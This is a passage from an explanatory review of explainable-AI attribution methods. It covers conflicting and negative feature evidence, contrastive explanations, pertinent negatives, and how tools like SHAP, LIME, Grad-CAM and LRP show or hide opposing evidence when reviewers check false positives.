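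Conflict can also be measured without attributions. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) compares how common each feature value is in the predicted class and in the other classes, and gives more weight to features that separate the classes well. This method doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it can miss evidence that exists only in combinations of features because it examines one feature at a time.

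### When positive and negative influences cancel

One feature can both raise and lower a neural network's output. Suppose the amount of a payment raises the log-odds of fraud by 2.0 through one part of the network, because the amount is unusually high, and lowers them by 1.9 through another, because it matches the customer's rent. An ordinary attribution method reports only the net effect, +0.1, which is the same number a reviewer would see for a feature that hardly mattered.

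*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), a method that scores each feature's positive and negative influences separately. For example, it could report 2.0 and 1.9 for a feature instead of a net score of 0.1.

Their own example is a single artificial neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain adds 0.9 to its input, and pain that gets worse with breathing subtracts 1. The neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it outputs zero when both symptoms are present. A small change to either symptom leaves the output at zero, so methods that rely on the gradient give both a score of zero. CAFE gives +0.9 to the chest pain and −0.9 to the pain that gets worse with breathing, because the second symptom cancelled an output of 0.9. The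 Shapley values are in between, at +0.45 and −0.45.

CAFE tracks positive and negative contributions separately through the network's layers. A positive weight preserves a contribution's sign, and a negative weight reverses it. When positive and negative contributions cancel at a neuron, a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the cancelled influence the method keeps. CAFE then works backwards to divide the positive and negative totals among the input features. The smaller total is the case's conflict score.

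Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on seven tabular datasets by measuring how well its scores predicted the change in the model's output when the inputs changed. With the setting at 0.5, CAFE did at least as well as every comparably fast method on standard neural networks. On a home-credit dataset, its error for the smaller changes was 11.9, compared with 12.4 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling and 13.8 for Integrated Gradients. The Shapley method was more accurate on a dataset of forest types, but more than ten times slower. These results support the way CAFE calculates its scores. They do not show that two separate scores are more useful than one, because Dejl and colleagues combined the positive and negative scores into one net score per feature.

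Cancellation appears to be common inside neural networks. Dejl and colleagues found that 49% of neurons in standard networks, and 30% in a kind of transformer for tabular data, received non-zero inputs but were inactive. These figures cover only internal components, so they do not measure how often recognisable features of a payment cancel out.

They also studied how conflict changes when the data become unfamiliar. In artificial data with two features that normally agreed, conflict rose when the features no longer agreed and fell when one was missing. They then trained image classifiers on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, where both digits indicated the correct class. Replacing the lower digit with a picture of clothing reduced the network's largest logit about as much as replacing it with a random digit, but only the random digit tended to increase the conflict.

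This gives a reason to expect more errors where evidence conflicts. If a long customer history and a familiar device nearly always occur together in the training data, the model has few examples of one without the other to learn from. But the clothing pictures were at least as unfamiliar as the random digits and did not increase conflict, so low conflict does not guarantee that a prediction is safe. Dejl and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They did not test whether conflict identifies individual false positives, and they say user studies are still necessary.

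### What do the attributions of false positives look like?

The most direct approach is to compare the attributions of false positives with those of true positives. Several studies have done so, but they usually leave out negative scores or the signs of the scores.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. It classified about 88% of the 172 test scans correctly. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output for Alzheimer's among the points of the scan, and averaged the heatmaps separately for true positives and false positives. The false-positive heatmaps showed less relevance than the true-positive ones, but generally in the same areas of the brain.

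These heatmaps leave out the evidence against Alzheimer's. At each step, a part of the network receives a share of relevance proportional to

(1 + β) × (its share of the positive contributions) − β × (its share of the negative contributions)

and Böhle and colleagues compared true and false positives with β = 0, which removes the second term. A healthy-looking region that lowered the network's output would not appear as negative on such a map. Their study therefore cannot show whether false positives had more opposing evidence than true ones.

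The lower relevance may also give a doctor no information beyond the model's output score. The method is designed to preserve total relevance from layer to layer, so it has less to distribute when a scan's output for Alzheimer's is lower.

Böhle and colleagues chose β = 0 because they were concerned that healthy tissue around a small damaged area would suppress the evidence of damage. Among correctly recognised patients, relevance in the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's, had a correlation of −0.56 with its size when β was 0, but only −0.36 when β was 1. In this case, giving more weight to negative contributions made the maps agree less well with a known sign of the disease. This is a reason to omit them from a map of where the disease is, but not from a check on whether the diagnosis is right.

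The closest comparison for fraud is *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a manuscript for which *PeerJ Computer Science* is seeking reviewers. It covers 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The researchers trained four kinds of model and set each threshold so that the model would flag at most 1% of honest transactions. The models caught 79% to 83% of the frauds, but at least 81% of their alerts were false.

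The researchers then calculated what share of the total SHAP score came from the three largest features. The average was about 54% for true alerts and 55% for false ones, and the two groups overlapped substantially. They conclude that explanations alone cannot reliably separate true alerts from false ones.

This is useful evidence about that measure but little evidence about negative attributions, because the calculation uses absolute values. A payment with scores of +3, +2 and −2 counts the same as one with +3, +2 and +2. True and false alerts could differ greatly in their negative scores and still have the same average.

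The strength of the attributions does not consistently separate false positives from true positives either. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) compared two models that detect biased wording in the news. False positives had larger SHAP scores on average than true positives in one model and smaller ones in the other, so a rule based on score size that worked for one would fail for the other.

Yi and colleagues did examine negative evidence specifically. They replaced one small patch of an image at a time with plausible alternatives from a generative model and calculated

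log( probability of the class with the patch / probability without it )

A patch with a negative score lowers the probability of the class. When researchers gradually removed these patches from ImageNet test images, the classifier's average confidence in its top answer rose, and they concluded that the patches had indeed counted against that answer.

The experiment supports the method, since the effects of single patches might not have carried over to the removal of many. But the definition leads us to expect an increase in confidence, and Yi and colleagues did not compare right answers with wrong ones. Negative evidence can also lower confidence in a correct answer. If removing the parachute's ropes made the classifier more confident, it would be more confident in the wrong answer, that the parachute was a balloon.

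Another of their examples required knowing the right answer. The classifier labelled an ox as a hartebeest, an African antelope. A map for "ox" shows that the face supported the correct class and the horns counted against it, because all the hartebeests in the training images had horns but not all the oxen did. The map explains the mistake well, but someone first has to choose "ox" as the class to map. *Less is More* (2025) likewise uses the true labels to locate the parts of misclassified images that support the correct class. Developers can do this after the fact, but a reviewer doesn't yet know the correct class.

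### False positives that came from positive scores

Hate-speech detection offers better evidence about what causes some false positives. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on 22,036 posts from the social network Gab, of which 1,941 were hateful. They looked for words that often led the model to flag harmless posts. A word qualified if at least about 65% of the posts containing it were false positives and its average attribution exceeded 0.45, meaning that hiding the word lowered the predicted probability of hate speech by more than 0.45 on average.

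The search produced 32 words, including names of groups, such as "muslim", "jewish", "gay" and "immigrant", and words like "nazi" that can occur in both hateful posts and discussions of history. During the next phase of training, Cai, Wunder and colleagues penalised the model for relying on these words in posts that it classified wrongly. In the final model, 45% of flagged posts were actually hateful, compared with 41% after ordinary training, but it caught only 53% of hateful posts, down from 59%. The share of flagged posts that were hateful varied by about five percentage points between training runs, so the improvement is uncertain.

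These false positives came from implausible evidence for the class, which showing positive scores would reveal. But even here, the attribution alone was not enough to identify a false positive. The search missed "homosexual" and "transgender", mainly because the model was more often right about posts with those words. Cai, Wunder and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reasons. A moderator who rejected every flag that relied on the name of a group would also reject some true positives.

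A study of missed spam gives a clearer example of outweighed evidence. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used SHAP to examine professionally formatted spam newsletters that a model had classified as legitimate. The model seemed to have learned the signs of spam it needed to recognise them, but the formatting had a stronger influence. For the class "legitimate", those signs would have been negative evidence worth showing. The same could happen in a false positive, but this was a false negative, and the researchers chose it knowing that the model was wrong.

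### A test with chest X-rays

To be useful, an explanation has to identify errors before anyone knows the right answer, and it has to improve on the model's confidence. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether saliency maps meet both requirements in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were false, depending on the model and the site.

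For each decision, they measured how strongly the attributions concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covered. An evenly spread map scored 1. Before the analysis, they had predicted that false positives would score lower than true positives, because the model would more often have relied on something irrelevant.

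At the original hospital, the maps separated true from false positives about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. Each model's confidence, measured as the distance from the decision threshold, did better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps were more informative, with an AUC of 0.62, but its confidence was still better at 0.69.

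Chapagai and colleagues then added the map measure to an error detector that already used confidence and the stability of the prediction when the image changed slightly. They fitted the detector at the original hospital and applied it at every site. Adding the measure changed the AUC for positive decisions by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the confidence intervals excluded gains above 0.011 for either model at any site.

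This is a fairly demanding test of the limit set out above, because the models were not well calibrated for the new hospitals. At Stanford, for example, the convolutional network detected fewer than 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at the original hospital. Confidence had therefore missed many errors that the attributions might reveal. Chapagai and colleagues also show that, for some networks, one popular kind of heatmap is an exact rearrangement of the class score, so it cannot provide independent evidence about the decision.

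The result applies more to implausible positive evidence than to outweighed negative evidence. The example maps show only positive attributions, and the measure records where the attribution falls, not how much of it opposes the finding. The test also uses software that reduces a map to one number. A radiologist would read the X-ray herself as well, and the argument from the model's inputs does not cover that.

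The relationship reversed between hospitals, as it did between datasets in Opoku and Banahene's work. At the original hospital, decisions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such decisions were more often right, and using the map made the detector worse. Selecting the half of the convolutional network's positive decisions with the highest confidence reduced the share of false positives there from 57% to 42%, while selecting the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

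## If a feature counts against one class, which class does it favour?

With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other. If a long customer history lowers the log-odds of fraud by 0.9, it raises the log-odds of an honest payment by the same amount. With three or more classes, readers can't tell from a negative score for one class which of the others the feature favours, so anyone who doubts the model's answer still has to work out the alternative.

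### Subtracting one class's score from another's

Suppose an image classifier has to choose between cat, dog and fox, and the animal in the picture has floppy ears. For that feature, the tool gives −0.4 for cat, +0.9 for dog and −1.0 for fox, all in logits. The contrastive attribution of a feature for class P rather than class Q is

score for P − score for Q

So the ears get −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3 for cat rather than dog, which counts against cat, and −0.4 − (−1.0) = +0.6 for cat rather than fox, which counts in favour of cat. A reader couldn't work out either result from the −0.4 alone.

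The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, because softmax divides both by the same total. Compared with the baseline, the ears therefore multiply the odds of cat against dog by about 0.27 and the odds of cat against fox by about 1.8. Subtracting scores also works for Shapley values, because they are averages of changes in the output. If the tool uses the same baseline for both classes, the difference between their scores is the Shapley value of the difference between their logits.

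The sign of a feature's logit score for a single class can mislead, because softmax ignores any amount added to every logit. Another model could score the ears +0.6 for cat, +1.9 for dog and 0.0 for fox and still give every picture the same probabilities as the first model. The score for cat is now positive, but its contrasts are still −1.3 with dog and +0.6 with fox.

Contrasts also clarify the earlier example, in which a login from a new device raised the logit for "stolen card" by 0.5 and for "hijacked account" by 2.0, and left "honest" unchanged. The login scores −1.5 for "stolen card" compared with "hijacked account", but +0.5 for "stolen card" compared with "honest". The comparison with "honest" is more useful to a reviewer looking for false positives.

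Subtraction does not remove the other problems with signs. Contrastive scores still depend on the baseline, and a suppressor variable can still get a large score.

### Contrasts in language models

Real classifiers use some features as evidence for a class when comparing it with one rival and as evidence against it when comparing it with another. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that reads a short biography and predicts which of 27 professions the person has. The model turns the text into a long list of numbers and computes each profession's logit as a weighted sum of them. The paper's method subtracts one profession's weights from another's to find the one direction in which the model separates the two, and discards everything else. It then masks some words and measures how much the predicted profession's share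 of the two professions' combined probability falls. If the share rises instead, the words were evidence for the other profession.

When the model predicted "physician", masking names and pronouns lowered the share for "physician" against "professor" by 0.6 percentage points on average, but raised it against "nurse" by 0.3. Both effects are small, but the largest effect was 10.5 points, for "paralegal" rather than "attorney". In the data, 9% of paralegals are men, compared with 62% of attorneys, so the model seems to use gender to tell apart two professions with otherwise similar biographies. An explanation of "paralegal" with no named alternative could easily leave this out.

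The problem is larger for a language model that predicts the next word, because it chooses among tens of thousands of candidates. In an example from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". An explanation of why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog". If the alternative is "walking", the explanation highlights "stop" instead.

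One of their methods deletes an input word and compares the effects on the two candidates:

(output for P with the word − output for P without it) − (output for Q with the word − output for Q without it)

They first checked the scores on sentences where grammar determines which word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" makes the last word "themselves" rather than "herself". Across twelve such patterns, contrastive scores generally identified the decisive word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers.

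Yin and Neubig then tested whether the scores help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred. They gave 4,000 answers, some without an explanation and some with one of four kinds. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Making the scores contrastive raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% for a gradient-based method and from 63.1% to 64.6% for the deletion method. The estimated gain of 1.5 percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.050). Participants called the deletion scores useful 47% of the time when the scores were not contrastive and 65% when they were, so the contrast improved their opinion of the explanation much more than their accuracy.

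When the model was wrong, which is the case relevant to false positives, participants predicted its choice with an average accuracy of 48.5% using ordinary scores and 52.3% using contrastive ones. But the Yin and Neubig paper also reports a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and word pairs, and it estimates a slight, non-significant decrease for the same cases, so the result is unclear. Nobody asked the participants whether the model's choice was correct.

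Later research has also used language models to write contrastive explanations, including the experiment by Buçinca and others described below.

### Evidence from what is absent

The absence of a feature can support the model's answer. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, but without sputum or chills, flu is more likely. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call sputum and chills pertinent negatives, which are features that must be absent for the model to give its answer. A pertinent negative therefore supports the answer, unlike a negative attribution, which counts against it.

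The two are easy to confuse in a list of symptoms, because the absence of a symptom is a feature value too. The LIME illustration of a flu diagnosis showed "no fatigue" in red, as evidence against flu. The same list could show "no chills" in green, as evidence for flu. But in an image, LIME can only remove parts that are present, so it cannot score the absence of a part.

To find pertinent negatives, Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the smallest addition to the input that changes the model's top answer. They minimise

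c × max{score of the original class − highest other score, −κ} + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

δ is what the method adds to the input. The first term falls as another class's score rises relative to the original class's, and stops falling once the other score is higher by κ. The other two terms, the sum of the absolute values of the additions and the sum of their squares, keep the additions few and small. The constants c and β set the balance between the three terms. An optional term keeps the altered input realistic.

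*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten "2" with empty regions that would turn it into a 0, an 8 or a 9 if filled in. A gap is therefore part of what makes the figure a 2 rather than a 0, and a method that scores only the strokes will leave it out.

Their own method looks for the regions where the smallest change would alter the model's answer, and the user can choose the comparison class. For a handwritten "7", the method highlights the upper left when the alternative is a 9, where a few more white pixels would make the 7 resemble a 9. When the alternative is a 2, it highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn the 7 into a 2.

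Pertinent negatives could help someone who reviews alerts. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied their method to a large company's invoices, which a neural network had rated low, medium or high risk. One high-risk invoice had a large amount, a risky type of goods and a vendor with only a post office box. The pertinent negatives were registration with the company and a business identification number, both of which the vendor lacked. A reviewer can check both, and if the vendor turns out to have registered last week, the alert may well be false.

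Experts judged whether the explanations for 45 invoices suited the model's grades. They accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They also accepted 90.3% of the features that the method had selected as sufficient for the grade, compared with 86.6% of the positive features from LIME. These figures measure how sensible the experts found the explanations, not whether the experts would have caught more wrong grades. Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest that their method could reduce false positives when a model diagnoses autism from brain scans, but they compared the explanations for only ten people and did not measure whether diagnoses improved.

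They prefer pertinent negatives to negative attributions because, they argue, somebody who asks why the model chose a class mostly wants the evidence for it, and the evidence against it is secondary. That seems reasonable if the person wants to understand the prediction. But a fraud reviewer has to decide whether the prediction is wrong, and the evidence against it is at least as relevant to that decision.

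### Who chooses the contrast?

The method of Dhurandhar and colleagues automatically contrasts the prediction with whichever class takes the smallest change to reach, which is not always the contrast the reader needs. For example, one medium-risk invoice was for a risky type of goods from a registered vendor in a high-risk country. High risk was closer than low risk, so the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. This explains why the invoice was not high risk, but a reviewer who suspects a false alarm would want to know why it was not low risk.

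The user could name the alternative herself, but this adds a step to every decision. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried a third option in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They predicted the answer a person would probably have given and explained why the AI's answer was better.

Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates, and a model trained on other laypeople's unaided choices predicted resistance training. For each exercise, the researchers multiplied how well it met each consideration, such as flexibility, by the weight an expert would give it. They then subtracted one exercise's results from the other's, as in the cat and dog example. The language model GPT-4 turned the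 differences into text. Participants read that resistance training may build muscle better but that pilates does more for flexibility, so the explanation expressed a negative contrastive score in words.

The researchers recruited 800 people online and analysed data from 628. Each participant answered five questions alone, then fourteen with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone, which measured what they had learned. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 71.4% of the time.

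| Help with the fourteen decisions | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong AI suggestions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted contrast learned more than people who saw only reasons for the AI's choice (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether it lasts. The contrast with the participant's own answer did not lead to significantly more learning than the one-sided explanation, and it made people feel less competent and less free in their choices than the predicted contrast did.

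The contrasts did not improve the decisions themselves. With the AI's help, participants got 58% right with one-sided explanations, 56% with the predicted contrast and 57% with the contrast to their own answer. These differences were not significant. Participants without AI got about 30% right. When the AI was wrong, participants with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without it. None of the contrasts significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI.

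However, the experiment was not a fair test of whether a contrast can expose an error, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted contrast was an even worse answer. Participants were comparing two bad exercises and often chose the better one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a contrast that is better than the AI's choice.

### When the contrast is badly chosen

Any contrastive explanation can mislead if the contrast is badly chosen, even if every number in it is correct. Suppose the floppy-eared animal is a dog, the model predicts "cat", and the tool compares "cat" only with "fox". The reader sees the +0.6 in favour of a cat but not the −1.3.

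Leaving the contrast out does not solve the problem, because people tend to supply one themselves. Jacovi and colleagues point out that readers may assume a different alternative from the one the explanation addresses, and that naming the alternative prevents this misunderstanding. They also examined some of a model's mistakes and found that the ordinary explanation usually matched one of the contrastive ones, so it may have contained a hidden contrast. This supports naming the contrast, but a reader who knows that the tool compared a cat with a fox still doesn't learn whether the feature favours the dog.

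Another reply is to choose a better contrast. In the exercise experiment, participants learned six percentage points more from predicted contrasts than from random ones, but this could be chance (p = 0.09). Random contrasts did no worse than one-sided explanations, so the experiment gives little evidence that a poor contrast does harm. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because even a random exercise was a fairly sensible choice, whereas considering a random medical treatment would usually waste a doctor's time. They expect predicting each person's answer individually to work better than using one model for everybody.

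But the contrast with the participant's own answer, which was a perfect match, did not reduce over-reliance either. Earlier studies had found that people accept fewer wrong suggestions if they decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this benefit disappeared because participants read a direct explanation of why their own answer was inferior, even when the AI was wrong. So the purpose of the explanation matters as well as the choice of contrast, because one written to defend the AI's answer can persuade people to abandon a correct answer.

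With only a few classes, a tool can show the feature's score for each one instead of choosing which to compare. A reader who sees −0.4 for cat, +0.9 for dog and −1.0 for fox can compare any two. This is impractical for a language model with tens of thousands of candidate words, so someone has to choose which alternatives to show. The correct answer would be the most useful alternative for exposing a mistake, but the tool cannot identify which one it is.

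When a fraud model has only two classes, a feature that counts against "fraud" favours "honest". If an alert is false, the correct answer can only be "honest", and a signed score in log-odds already compares the two classes.

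## What do explanation tools show now, and why do some leave negative scores out?

Explanation tools for tables and text usually show both positive and negative scores, while tools for images usually show only the regions that supported the prediction. Some image tools calculate negative scores but hide them. Others use a method that discards the opposing evidence during the calculation, so they have no negative scores to show.

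### Tables and text

SHAP's main display for a single prediction is the waterfall plot. It starts at the baseline and adds a bar for each feature, red if the feature raised the output and blue if it lowered it, until it reaches the model's output. SHAP orders the bars by size, whatever their sign, and draws ten rows by default. If there are more features than rows, the plot merges those with scores closest to zero into one row. The total stays correct, but if a +0.3 and a −0.3 are both merged, they cancel out and the user sees neither.

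The worked example in SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide shows why developers want both positive and negative scores. A model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, and a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted probability. This is odd, because people with investments tend to be better off. A second chart, covering many people, shows that small gains lower the prediction more than no gain does. SHAP's developers do not know why and recommend a closer look at the data. A plot with only positive bars would not have shown them this effect.

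SHAP's force plot draws the same scores as two sets of arrows, one for features that raise the output and one for features that lower it. By default, it labels a feature only if its score, ignoring signs, is more than 5% of the total for all features. In Alert A, the payment with a long customer history, that total is 5.8, so the cut-off is 0.29 and even the usual hour, at −0.3, gets a label.

Snowflake's *Force plots* describes the data platform's own version, which has the same colours and cut-off, but its baseline is 0.0 unless the analyst enters the model's average prediction. A reader who added Alert A's five scores to 0 would get +3.4, a fraud probability of 0.97, when the model's output was +0.4.

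LIME draws a two-sided bar chart for text and tables, with the features that support the class on the right and those that count against it on the left. It sorts the features by size, regardless of sign.

At least one commercial fraud product shows both signs too. *Decoding the Black Box* (Thieme, 2026) describes a waterfall chart that the credit bureau Equifax has added to its payment-fraud tool for transaction reviewers. Equifax's score goes up when a payment looks safer, so a negative contribution is evidence of fraud, the reverse of every example so far. A reviewer used to explanations of a fraud probability would misread every sign. Equifax addresses this by labelling the two groups "risk factors" and "safety factors", which is clearer than a plus or minus sign. Thieme, a product director at the company, says the chart makes reviews faster and more accurate but gives no measurements.

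Tools differ in how they use colours as well as signs. In SHAP, red means a feature raised the output, but in the version of LIME for the programming language R, red marks the parts of an image that contradict the prediction.

### Image tools that calculate negative scores and hide them

LIME explains an image by dividing it into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and estimating a positive or negative weight for each one. A separate function then draws the result. According to LIME's documentation, this function draws five superpixels by default and leaves out those with negative weights, because its "positive_only" option is on. A developer can include them by turning that option off.

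Most users apparently don't change the setting. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), a theoretical study of LIME, users generally highlight the superpixels with the highest positive weights, usually five.

Several other tools have copied this default. R Documentation's *Display image explanations as superpixel areas* notes that people may want to see the areas that support a classification, contradict it, or both, but the function it describes leaves out the contradicting areas unless the user asks for them. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2022), the manual for the same R package, describes a chart for tabular data that has no such filter and shows each selected feature with its weight, whether positive or negative.

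visualime, another implementation of LIME for images, colours supporting segments green and assigns no colour to opposing ones. Captum, a widely used explanation library for the PyTorch framework, lets the user choose between positive scores, negative scores, both, or absolute values. Its image function shows the positive ones by default, although its text display colours words of both signs.

Some other tools include negative scores. DIANNA, an explanation library that uses LIME for images, turns the positive-only option off by default. A medical-imaging library from the research group frankkramer-lab offers a "pro" map of the regions that support a diagnosis and a "con" map of those that count against it. Both maps use a scale from 0 to 1, so a doctor can see where the opposing evidence is but not how strong it is relative to the supporting evidence.

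| Display | Negative scores shown by default? | What the display selects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP waterfall plot | yes | largest scores by size, the rest merged |
| SHAP force plot | yes | labels for scores above 5% of the total size |
| LIME bar chart | yes | sorted by size |
| LIME image function | no | five highest positive weights |
| R Documentation image function | no | positive weights above 0.02 |
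| visualime | no | highest weights, up to a fifth of the image |
| DIANNA with LIME | yes | depends on the settings |
| Captum image function | no | positive scores |

### Which features fit on a short list?

Even a tool that shows both signs often has room for only a few features, so the way it ranks them affects whether negative scores appear. Ranking by absolute value puts −0.9 before +0.8. Ranking by signed value puts every negative score below every positive one, which usually leaves negative scores out of a short list.

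Suppose a fraud reviewer's screen can show only three features of Alert A. The third column below shows the log-odds she would get by adding the visible scores to the baseline of −3.0.

| Rule | Features shown | Log-odds | Implied probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest signed value | new device, foreign merchant, amount | +1.6 | 0.83 |
| Largest size | new device, foreign merchant, long history | −0.1 | 0.48 |
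| Largest size, plus a row for the rest | the same three, and +0.5 for the other two | +0.4 | 0.60 |

Ranking by size is also inaccurate. It includes the customer's history but leaves out the high amount, so this alert looks less suspicious than it is. Only the version with a row for the remaining features, which adds one line, shows the model's actual output.

Ranking by size can also omit all the opposing evidence. Suppose another alert has positive scores of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 and eight negative scores of −0.3 each. A list of the three largest scores would show only positive ones, although the negative ones add up to −2.4. If the list included a row labelled "eight other features: −2.4", the reviewer would see that a lot counted against the alert, though not which features.

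Image explanations also have room for only a few features. For the parachute that a classifier labelled as a balloon, suppose LIME gives the fabric +0.30, a patch of ropes −0.28, and other patches +0.12, +0.08, −0.07, +0.05 and +0.03. The default picture shows the five positive patches, including one that contributed only 0.03, but leaves out the ropes, which had the second-largest effect. With both signs allowed, the ropes and the −0.07 patch replace the two weakest positive patches.

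A designer could instead reserve space for both positive and negative scores. If the user gives visualime a colour for opposing segments, it divides the highlighted area evenly between supporting and opposing segments. This guarantees that the user sees some opposing evidence, but a picture with very weak opposing evidence can look as contested as one where that evidence nearly changed the answer.

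### Methods that discard the opposing evidence

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. The late layers of such a network contain feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image the network found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class's score with respect to the cells of that map. The weight is positive if more of the pattern would raise the score. Grad-CAM then computes

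heatmap = ReLU( Σ w_k × A_k )

where A_k is the k-th feature map and w_k is its weight. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero.

Suppose that at one spot in the parachute picture, a map for fabric has the value 2 and a weight of +0.8 for "balloon", and a map for ropes has the value 4 and a weight of −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4, which the heatmap shows as zero. An empty patch of sky would also show as zero, so the viewer cannot tell that this spot counted against "balloon".

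Grad-CAM applies the ReLU last, so a developer can keep the negative values by leaving it out. Captum's version leaves it out by default and returns both positive and negative values. But a user who passes the result to Captum's image function with its default settings loses the negative values.

Older methods remove the sign in ways that are harder to undo. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) examines two of them. The first, a sensitivity map, measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each pixel and ignores the direction of the response. Even with the direction included, the map would not identify evidence against the prediction, because it shows only the effect of changing a pixel. The second, deconvolution, sends a signal backwards through the network and applies a ReLU at each rectified layer.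 Each ReLU discards negative evidence, so users cannot recover it from the final picture.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation treats the two signs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods, some of which keep negative evidence and some of which do not. It starts with the network's output for one class, calls that amount "relevance", and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. The basic rule is

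R_j = Σ_k ( a_j × w_jk / z_k ) × R_k

Here a_j is the output of neuron j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and z_k is the sum of everything neuron k receives. Each neuron gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the network's output.

For example, in a very small fraud network, the first hidden neuron receives +4 from a new device and −1 from a long customer history, so it outputs 3. The second receives +2 from the long history, so it outputs 2. The logit for fraud is the first neuron's output minus half the second's, or 3 − 1 = 2.

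LRP starts with this 2 and gives each neuron a relevance equal to its contribution, +3 for the first and −1 for the second. The first neuron's +3 splits into +4 for the device and −1 for the history. The second neuron's −1 goes entirely to the history, because nothing else activated it. The final scores are +4 for the new device and −2 for the long history, which add up to 2.

The z+ rule changes the formula by replacing every negative contribution with zero:

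R_j = Σ_k ( (a_j × w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i × w_ik)⁺ ) × R_k

The ⁺ means "this value if it is positive, otherwise zero". *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) starts this version from the sum of the positive contributions to the logit, which is 3 here. All 3 goes to the first neuron, and from there to the new device.

| Rule | New device | Long history | Total |
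| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic rule | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| z+ rule | +3 | 0 | 3 |

The long history lowered the logit in two ways, and the z+ result shows neither. The device's score also changes from 4 to 3, so the z+ scores are not simply the basic scores without the negative ones. Someone who has only the z+ result cannot recover the −2.

Two other rules keep both signs. The ε rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator in the basic formula, which prevents huge scores when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. The α–β rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

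R_j = Σ_k ( α × share of positive contributions + β × share of negative contributions ) × R_k

with α + β = 1. Samek and colleagues use α = 2 and β = −1. At the first hidden neuron, which has a relevance of 3, this gives the device +6 and the history −3, compared with +4 and −1 under the basic rule. So the size of a negative score depends partly on the rule, even for the same network and the same payment. (The setting that Böhle and colleagues used for their Alzheimer's maps divides relevance in the same way as the z+ rule.)

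In tests on three large image collections, Samek and colleagues found that LRP identified the regions that mattered to the classifier better than sensitivity maps or deconvolution did. This is weak evidence that LRP did better because it keeps negative scores, since it also differs from both methods in other ways. For example, LRP keeps the total relevance constant, which deconvolution does not.

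### Do the negative regions just belong to another class?

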